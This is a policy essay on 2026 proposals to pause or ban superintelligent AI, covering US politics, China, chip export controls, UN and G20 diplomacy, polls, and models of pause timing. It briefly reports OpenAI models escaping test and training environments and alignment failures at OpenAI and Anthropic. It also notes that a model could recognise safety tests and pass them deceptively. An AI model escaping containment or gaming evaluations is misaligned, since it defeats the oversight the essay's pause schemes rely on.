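The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act was unlikely to pass when its sponsors introduced it. The Republican-controlled Congress had struggled to agree even on much weaker rules (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Ten days earlier, House Speaker Mike Johnson had rejected an "emergency moratorium," saying "China will overlap us" (Murphy, 2026, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*). He wanted AI companies to meet lawmakers and work out a balance.

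That meeting took place at the White House on 29 September, with Trump, members of his cabinet, and executives including Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Johnson called it one of the most historic gatherings of its kind, but Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that he promised "steady hands" and no legislation. Some House Democrats had asked him to delay the autumn recess until Congress passed AI safeguards (CBS News, *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*).

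Trump's objections go beyond timing. At the United Nations on 22 September, he repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI. He said the United States was winning the race and that "whoever wins superintelligence wins." Sanders thinks Trump is mainly worried about the economic effects of a slowdown.

Johnson's and Trump's objections leave little room for any pause. Johnson rejects a pause that binds only the United States, because China would catch up. An agreement that also bound China would meet that objection, but Trump rejects international control. David Sacks, the former Trump official who dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down by themselves, would presumably tolerate a voluntary pause. Companies under commercial pressure are least able to sustain that kind.

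### What the November elections changed

The elections on 3 November decided who will sit in Congress from January 2027, but Trump remains president until January 2029. He can veto a ban, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds majority in both chambers, or 67 senators if all of them vote. Any ban before 2029 therefore needs either Trump's signature or many Republican votes, whichever party controls Congress. So the Republican support Casar hopes to win for a narrower bill matters more than his own party's gains or losses.

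Bills lapse at the end of each two-year Congress, so Sanders and Casar will have to reintroduce theirs unless it passes in the next few weeks. In a Senate speech in early December, Sanders called AI a "national emergency" and again demanded a pause and a ban, as Newsweek reported in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (2026).

The Future of Life Institute responded to the Senate results with a statement headed "The pro-human movement is winning". The institute campaigns for a halt, so its statement is weak evidence that voters wanted one. Some Republicans are sympathetic. Steve Bannon signed the institute's 2025 call for a prohibition and attended a conference on AI with Sanders in September. But Amy Kremer, a member of the Republican National Committee and a prominent critic of data centres, asked for "guardrails" that also make sure China doesn't win, according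 to *Mike Johnson rejects AI moratorium, warns China could win AI race* (2026). Republicans who agree with Kremer might vote for testing or liability rules and still oppose a pause.

U.S. states can act without Congress. In September Governor Gavin Newsom signed an order to speed up a California law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies, and Maryland's governor announced a plan of his own. A California law could reach most of the leading American developers because so many are based there, but a state cannot negotiate a treaty with China.

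### China's position

In his September essay on slowing development, Amodei also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad. China's commerce ministry replied that the essay was more evidence that America was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) observes that the ministry treated an executive's personal essay as though it were White House policy.

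The state-run Global Times gathered three Chinese researchers who also objected. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, complained that Amodei accepts the need for Chinese cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, who directs robotics research at an institute in Shenzhen, argued that a company becomes "strategic infrastructure" once people describe AI as deciding national security and the future of civilisation. The three criticised Amodei's terms and motives without denying that AI could escape human control.

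Chinese officials have acknowledged the risk of losing control of AI for several years. The government's Global AI Governance Initiative, from October 2023, calls for AI to remain under human control at all times. A safety framework that a Chinese standards committee published in September 2024 lists the risk that future AI might copy itself, acquire outside resources and try to seize control from people. In November 2024, Xi Jinping and President Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Senior Chinese scientists, including the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, had joined Western colleagues in Beijing that March in proposing that no AI should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Casar's "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement) is a cruder version of that proposal.

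The 2023 initiative also opposes blocs that keep other countries from developing AI, and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain, plainly a reference to American export controls. Like the complaints about Amodei, this suggests China would negotiate about loss of control more readily if the United States also negotiated about chips. Neither the official documents nor the scientists' proposal commits China to a halt.

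AI safety was on the agenda when Xi made a state visit to Washington, in the same week that Sanders and Casar introduced their bill. By the end of November the two governments had not announced a pause, though Amodei welcomed White House moves towards a shared hotline for incidents. A hotline would help in an emergency like the break-in at Hugging Face. It would also give officials some practice at exchanging information, which is an early stage of the gradual approach that MIRI recommends, but it would not require anyone to stop training.

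### What chip export controls buy

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. The controls can give American developers time to slow down without losing first place. If two developers have equally good algorithms and both increase their training compute at the frontier's usual rate of fivefold a year, the one with less compute reaches any given scale later, by ln(*r*)/ln(5) years, where *r* is the ratio between them:

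| Compute advantage | Resulting lead |
| --- | --- |
| 2 times | 5 months |
| 5 times | 1 year |
| 10 times | 17 months |
| 25 times | 2 years |

Amodei hopes for an extra year or two to work on alignment. On this simple model, democracies would need 5 to 25 times China's compute to slow down alone for that long without China catching up. The real lead is probably shorter, since algorithms spread and a rival can train on a leading model's answers. Theft of a model's weights could erase the lead at once. In 2025, MIRI estimated that the nearest Chinese company was only about six months behind.

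Enforcement has also been uneven, and smugglers have taken large numbers of advanced chips into China. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. In effect, he gave up part of the American lead for money, when he could instead have asked China to let inspectors monitor the chips.

A large American lead makes a joint pause harder to achieve. If both countries froze development today, China would stay behind for as long as the pause lasted, while American companies kept selling the better models. The country behind already has more reason to cheat, and Chinese leaders could reasonably suspect that the United States wanted to use a treaty to preserve its advantage. The export controls also give China a strong reason to build a separate chip industry. That would make verification harder,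 because it depends heavily on watching a few manufacturers in Taiwan, the Netherlands and elsewhere. If China made chips without those manufacturers, inspectors could trace them only with Chinese help.

Smuggling is another obstacle. If China joined a chip registry, it would have to declare hundreds of thousands of chips smuggled to its companies, and American prosecutors could use the list to find the sellers. A deal would therefore probably have to include an amnesty.

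This is not a reason for the United States to drop the controls before it negotiates, because lifting them is one of the few things it could offer. MIRI's plan relies on a similar trade, in which countries that join get access to monitored chips. But the trade works only if the controls can end. Amodei wants to keep them alongside any cooperation with China, and Sanders and Casar's summary lists them among the ways to stop superintelligence abroad. If the controls stayed in place regardless, Chinese negotiators would want to know what they would gain by complying.

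### The United Nations in September 2026

AI dominated the opening of the UN General Assembly in the third week of September. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) reports that on the Monday the UN's scientific panel on AI warned that safeguards were "unravelling" after the attack on Hugging Face. Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries that day in declaring that people must keep control of AI.

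Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" the next day, in his farewell address to world leaders. France's Emmanuel Macron and Finland's Alexander Stubb also asked for stronger controls. In the same session, Trump rejected international governance. On the Wednesday, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told the Security Council that countries should cooperate on common tests and disclose incidents more fully.

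Guterres's phrase shows that pacing had moved from company essays into diplomacy within two weeks. But he could not impose it. The United States and China each have a veto in the Security Council, and 22 countries are only about a ninth of the UN's members. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the calls but said they were not enough. He wanted every country to license AI companies, make executives criminally liable for serious harm, and halt the most dangerous work, starting with recursive self-improvement. Countries without frontier developers could still enforce some of this by closing their markets to companies that refused to comply.

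### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain has the most developed diplomatic plan. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned a parliamentary committee that AI might soon develop with little or no human involvement. He had been talking to AI company leaders and the AI Security Institute, and he asked the institute to publish its letter briefing him on the growing risks. The letter gave his warning a technical source inside government, whereas governments otherwise hear about frontier AI mainly from the companies that sell it.

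Burnham wants the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China, to agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), lists four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about the risks and report incidents quickly.
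- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The second and third are close to what Anthropic and OpenAI have already begun to do with outside evaluators. The first could be much stronger. If a company had to show, before training its next model, that the model would do what people want, no company could honestly pass, and the compact would halt development until safety is shown. If the guardrail only describes a goal, companies can agree with it and continue development. Burnham has not asked anyone to stop, so he probably means the weaker version.

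The G20 works by consensus, so Britain will need Trump's agreement or a text vague enough for him to accept. G20 declarations are also not legally binding. One practical advantage of the plan is that the AI Security Institute already tests frontier models. The institute will publish proposals for international testing standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and Burnham has offered its expertise to other countries. Shared standards would help a later pause, because the parties would need to agree on how to measure whether a model is dangerous. Britain is also putting another £500 million into testing, AI-powered cyber defence and the protection of public services.

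### Public opinion

Polls show broad support for safety rules and somewhat less for a halt. The difference is clearest when one survey covers both, as Elsey and Moss of the research group Rethink Priorities did in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (2023). In 2025 Gallup asked whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant slower AI development. The Future of Life Institute's poll that year, which accompanied its call for a prohibition, was about superintelligence itself.

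| Poll | US adults | Support for rules | Support for a halt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rethink Priorities, 2023 | 2,444 | 70% wanted a federal agency to regulate AI, as one does for drugs | 51% supported a pause on some kinds of AI development, and 25% opposed it |
| Gallup, 2025 | 3,128 | 80% wanted to keep the rules even at the cost of speed | No question |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | 2,000 | 73% wanted strong regulation | 64% wanted no superintelligence until it is proven safe, or ever |

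The 64% includes both people who would accept a safe superintelligence and people who never want one, so it overstates support for a permanent ban like Sanders and Casar's. Respondents were also judging a technology that doesn't exist yet, which they can oppose without giving up anything they use. The institute that paid for the poll wanted a high number, though the result is fairly close to those of the other polls.

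All three polls predate the attack on Hugging Face, and support for a halt may have grown since. A more recent survey, conducted in 2026 by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, found that 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from 41% a year earlier. These people might support a ban on new data centres but have no opinion on superintelligence.

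The questions also leave out the argument Johnson relies on. People who favour a pause might change their minds if they heard that China would continue, or support it more strongly if they heard that inspectors could check on both countries. Congress would learn much more about whether voters would accept a coordinated pause from a poll that put each version to half of the same sample.

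## Pausing early, pausing late and slowing down compared

Governments that agreed to pause would still have to choose when to begin. An early pause would start while the best models were still far from able to overpower people, and a late one just before they could, probably after AI had taken over most AI research. The gap between the two may be small by December 2026 if Lifland and colleagues are right that AI could outdo human AI researchers in 2027.

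How long a pause could last depends on who joins it. A single developer can slow down until its rivals catch up, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead", but the leading companies are only months apart. It could also stop competing and publish safety research for others, though the companies that carried on would still be dangerous. A national law could hold back every company in one country, and Carlsmith is comparatively optimistic about that. A pause of several years would need rival countries to take part.

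### The margin for error in an early pause

Some people want to wait to pause until AI reaches human level. They think AI won't be catastrophically dangerous before then, and that human-level AI could help with safety research. Dickens (2026), in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, replies that a pause would be harder to achieve then than now.

Enforcement is one reason to prefer an early pause to a late one. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months as algorithms improve. Suppose dangerous AI would need 100 times the effective compute (counting better algorithms as if they were extra chips) of today's best model, but only twice that of the best model at the start of a late pause. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the computing power used for the best model when the pause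 began would need about 6.6 years to build dangerous AI after an early pause and 2.9 years after a late one. The project could also use the strongest existing models as researchers, and these would be much more capable after a late pause.

An early pause also allows for mistakes about where the danger begins. If dangerous AI turned out to need a tenth of the expected compute, the early pause in this example would still begin in time, but the late one would begin after developers had passed the danger point.

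The main drawback of pausing early is that safety researchers would have only weaker models to study. They would also get less help from AI, and Carlsmith thinks human alignment researchers are so scarce and slow that a hard version of the problem would take them a very long time. Yudkowsky and Soares would use the pause to make people more intelligent so that they could solve alignment. Carlsmith expects most versions of this plan to take more than a decade, and thinks the enhanced researchers might still need to study real AI systems.

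Karnofsky (2023), in *We're not ready*, worried that calling for a pause too early might produce a partial one, with rules in some countries but not others. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, adds that people who decided an early pause had been pointless might refuse a later one that would do more good.

### Why late time may be worth more

Bostrom thinks a pause would do the most good once developers have a system capable of AGI but haven't yet deployed it widely. Researchers could then study the actual system in containment and use it to speed up their work. He expects a "safety windfall" at first, then slower progress as researchers run out of easy problems. In one of his scenarios, the risk of catastrophe falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for the following five, and 2% a year after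 that.

At those rates, the first 1.3 years would remove 48% of the risk. If safety improved by only 5% a year before AGI, the same reduction would take nearly 13 years. The best pause in this scenario is 1.3 years, whether the starting risk is 20% or 50%. In some other scenarios, Bostrom finds that developers should speed up before AGI to reach the windfall sooner.

Bostrom chose these rates to illustrate the idea, and nobody has measured them. The events of 2026 give the idea some support, because researchers could finally study models that attacked real computer systems. But OpenAI's models escaped from both their test and training environments that year. A late pause would leave a much more dangerous system in the laboratory, and it might escape or be stolen.

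A late pause also depends on noticing the danger and acting quickly. If AI were advancing at four times today's pace, a two-month argument about whether to stop would allow as much progress as eight months does now. In 2026, OpenAI needed two months to understand what its agents were doing.

### The benefits that a pause delays

Bostrom argues that pauses should be short because about 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most diseases and reverse ageing. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

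He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average and that a successful superintelligence would raise this to about 1,400. Launching it today would then increase life expectancy if the chance that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

This compares launching now with never launching. Waiting is better than either if safety improves fast enough, and Bostrom calculates the best wait in years as:

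t = ln[*p*(*m* + *r*) / (*m* − *n*)] / *r*

Here *p* is the chance of catastrophe if developers launch today, *m* is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, *n* is the death rate afterwards, and *r* is the rate at which the risk falls. The best time to launch is when the safety gained by waiting slightly longer offsets the extra chance of dying before launch.

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* uses annual death rates of 2.5% before launch and 0.07% after. If safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year (*r* = 0.105), Bostrom's formula gives a best wait of 8.1 months from a starting risk of 20% and 9.4 years from 50%. If the risk falls by 50% a year, the wait from 50% shortens to 3.9 years because the work is done sooner. If it falls by only 1% a year, the best choice under the formula is to launch immediately, because waiting reduces the risk so little.

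Estimates of how many people would miss the benefits because of a delay depend heavily on the assumed death rate. Bostrom gets an annual rate of 2.5% by dividing one by the 40 years people have left, but most people die late in life, so far fewer than 2.5% will die next year. Carlsmith uses about 0.75%, or 60 million deaths a year among 8 billion people, and considers Bostrom's figure much too high. For a short delay, the lower figure is the better guide.

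Carlsmith also wants to give great weight to future generations, whose interests Bostrom leaves out. For them, the main drawback of waiting is the chance that something else, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, destroys civilisation first. Carlsmith puts this chance at roughly 0.1% a year. The table applies Bostrom's formula to all three figures, with safety still improving by 10% a year. The last row assumes that superintelligence would remove the other dangers entirely.

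| Yearly cost of waiting | Best wait from a 20% risk | Best wait from a 50% risk | Risk at launch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5% (Bostrom's death rate) | 8 months | 9 years | 19% |
| 0.75% (current death rate) | 11 years | 20 years | 6% |
| 0.1% (other threats to civilisation) | 29 years | 38 years | 0.9% |

The waits in the middle row are slightly too long, because the people now alive would die at a higher rate as they aged. No government could count on safety improving by 10% a year for decades, and slower progress makes a higher risk acceptable. If safety improved by 3% a year, the last figure would rise to about 3%. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

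In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom writes that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. Even so, a policy of launching at a 19% risk of extinction follows from assuming a death rate about three times too high for the next few years and ignoring everyone not yet born.

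A pause would also do less harm if people could keep using existing AI for medicine. Bostrom thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years if people became confident that a treatment would soon cut age-related decline by 90%. A pause would do more harm if existing AI made biological attacks easier and defences didn't keep up. Carlsmith notes that this is a reason to pause earlier, if at all, because weaker models would pose less of this danger during the pause.

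### Preparing now and stopping on a trigger

Governments could prepare the means to stop without committing to a date, and use them when the evidence of danger gets stronger. Carlsmith calls this preparation "building the brakes". It would include chip registries, trained inspectors and agreed tests. *The architecture of a pause* (Sloan, 2026) quotes a promise by Anthropic to research and help build the systems that a credible pause would need.

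Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated pausing*, worked out a trigger scheme for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation:

1. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous abilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it, along with similar models.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause their own similar models.
4. The developer contains the model, investigates why it failed and tries to make it safer.
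5. Developers resume only when they meet agreed safety thresholds.

Developers would also hold back related research and restrict access to similar models already in use. They couldn't release the weights of frontier models publicly, because nobody can recall a downloaded model.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, in which developers pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement with each other, give one shared auditor the right to alert them all, or are required by law to pause. A shared auditor might reduce the antitrust problem, since competitors would deal with the auditor rather than with one another. METR has already investigated an incident at OpenAI and placed staff at Anthropic, so it has some of the experience a shared auditor would need.

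The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 resembled the second step, although incidents rather than planned capability tests triggered them. The third step was missing because no rival had to pause too.

Alaga and Schuett leave open the difficult questions of how dangerous an ability must be to trigger a pause and which models count as similar. They listed finding software vulnerabilities as a potentially dangerous ability, but Claude Mythos Preview has since used it to help defenders. A strict threshold might have paused the whole industry over that model, but a loose one might never trigger a pause.

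An AI system's abilities are harder for it to hide than its aims, but a test of ability alone can't show that a pause should end. Bostrom's models show that tests can help if decisions depend on the results. In one scenario, using tests increases the average wait from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the risk at launch from 20.2% to 17.3%. However, he assumes that a system with a 20% risk has a 20% chance of failing each test. A system that recognised the tests might fail much less often, and the benefit could disappear.

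The trigger should also allow for slow reactions. If companies and governments need four months to confirm a result and stop, the trigger has to go off at least four months before the danger. A trigger based on how much AI speeds up AI research would probably give more warning than one based on AI's ability to seize control. Developers may already be close to the research threshold, and most of the means of verifying a pause don't exist yet.

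### Slowing down instead of stopping

*An AI slowdown is better than a pause* argues that, after the alignment failures at OpenAI and Anthropic, slowing progress makes more sense than halting it. A slowdown can add as much time as a pause, but researchers would keep getting new models to study, governments wouldn't have to guess the best moment to stop, and less unused hardware would build up.

A pause puts all the extra time at one level of capability, so whether it is better or worse than slowing down depends on how well the moment is chosen. Waiting periods between models are a compromise, because they take up a larger share of the time as progress accelerates.

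A reader of the essay objected that a steady slowdown doesn't depend on whether anyone understands the new models, and would rather pause until scientists broadly agree that they solidly understand the most powerful existing AI. A slowdown is also harder to verify than a halt in which clusters are switched off.

Carlsmith would have developers meet a safety standard before each new level of capability, rather than pause once and then resume the race unchanged. Regulators would also consider how quickly unapproved projects were catching up, and might accept more risk from a careful developer if a careless one were about to overtake it. This would slow development, and pause it whenever safety work wasn't going well.

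### Objections and replies

**Compute overhang.** If training compute kept growing fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, developers could use 15 times as much effective compute after a one-year pause and 225 times as much after two years. If they used it all at once, people would have no chance to adapt to the models in between. These figures are probably too high, because companies would buy fewer chips if they couldn't train with them, and a pause would slow research on algorithms. Governments could also cap chip production and raise the training limits gradually. A limit that tripled every two months would spread a 15-fold increase over about five months. But competing companies would press governments to raise the limits faster, and extra chips would let companies run more copies of existing models even during the pause. The overhang grows with the length of the pause,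 so it is a bigger problem for a long early pause than for a short late one.

**Secret programmes.** A pause might drive development underground, or into the military if the pause exempted national security. At the rate Carlsmith cites, a secret project with 10% of the frontier's compute would match the paused frontier in a little over two years (range 1.4 to 3.9), and one with 1% would need about four and a half. Carlsmith replies that most current research depends on large numbers of chips, so a ban would probably slow that research. He thinks a large coalition could be reasonably confident of preventing catastrophic AI for at least a few years, which he considers the most valuable years for alignment research. This argument doesn't support a pause of several decades.

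A pause that binds only careful companies or democracies could leave superintelligence to less careful developers or authoritarian governments. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a country has a 50% chance of causing extinction if it builds superintelligence first, and its rival has a 60% chance. If pausing would lower the country's own risk by five percentage points, it reduces the overall risk only when the chance of handing the lead to the rival is below one in three. A coordinated pause avoids most of this problem by stopping both sides, and a developer that pauses only for as long as its lead allows can resume before a rival overtakes it. Carlsmith warns, though, that an international body which approves new models might leak the leader's methods to its rivals. He also thinks AI safety advocates have been too reluctant to admit that slowing down could help authoritarian governments.

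**A pause that never ends.** Bostrom compares the people in charge of a pause to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. Each time the date to resume arrived, they could find a reason to wait longer. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month nuclear moratorium that led to the permanent closure of its reactors. An expiry date would help, because leaders would have to renew the pause to keep it going, but it could also end the pause before anyone had solved the problem. Carlsmith opposes demanding formal proof of safety, since waiting has risks too. He also doubts that a permanent ban is possible, because any pause will be too imperfect to last. If secret projects can overtake law-abiding companies within a few years of a pause, it is unlikely to prevent superintelligence for ever. A ban could still bind those companies long after it had stopped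 working.

**Enforcement could lead to tyranny.** Governments can monitor large data centres without monitoring most people, but ensuring that nobody was developing better algorithms would require surveillance that Carlsmith finds much more frightening. He also fears that enforcement would concentrate AI in one project or country. Within a country, a regulator can approve aircraft without building any, but no equally neutral body exists to oversee the United States and China. Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among several independent institutions, publishing what they do and giving their powers an end date. He points out that an unrestrained race could also let one company or government gain too much power. An early pause would need less intrusive enforcement at first, because dangerous AI would still require a large data centre. Better algorithms would eventually remove that advantage.

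### When one year of delay is worth its cost

Suppose a one-year pause would lower the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone by *d* percentage points if it works. Waiting costs *c* points, the share of people who die during the year and miss the benefits of superintelligence. With probability *f* the pause fails, because a less careful developer carries on, and the risk rises by *h* points instead. On average, the pause then gains:

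(1 − *f*)(*d* − *c*) − *fh*

The table uses Carlsmith's 0.75 points for *c* and an illustrative 2 points for *h*. It assumes that safe superintelligence would end ordinary deaths immediately, which overstates the harm of waiting. One point represents about 80 million people.

| Yearly reduction in risk | Pause certain to work | 25% chance it fails | 50% chance it fails | 75% chance it fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
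| 0.5 points | −0.3 | −0.7 | −1.1 | −1.6 |
| 1 point | +0.3 | −0.3 | −0.9 | −1.4 |
| 2 points | +1.3 | +0.4 | −0.4 | −1.2 |
| 5 points | +4.3 | +2.7 | +1.1 | −0.4 |
| 10 points | +9.3 | +6.4 | +3.6 | +0.8 |

A one-year pause that lowers the risk by one percentage point is worthwhile only if the chance of failure is below 11%. For someone who cares mainly about future generations, the loss from waiting falls to 0.1 points and the limit rises to 31%. If the pause lowers the risk by five points, it is worthwhile for people alive today at a chance of failure of up to 68%.

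In Bostrom's scenario, a year of work lowers a 20% risk by 1 point if done before AGI and by 8.6 points if done right after it. A late pause with a 60% chance of failure would therefore gain 1.9 points on average, while an early pause with a 5% chance of failure would gain 0.1. But if researchers could learn enough from today's models to cut the risk by 20% a year, the early pause would gain 3 points and be the better choice.
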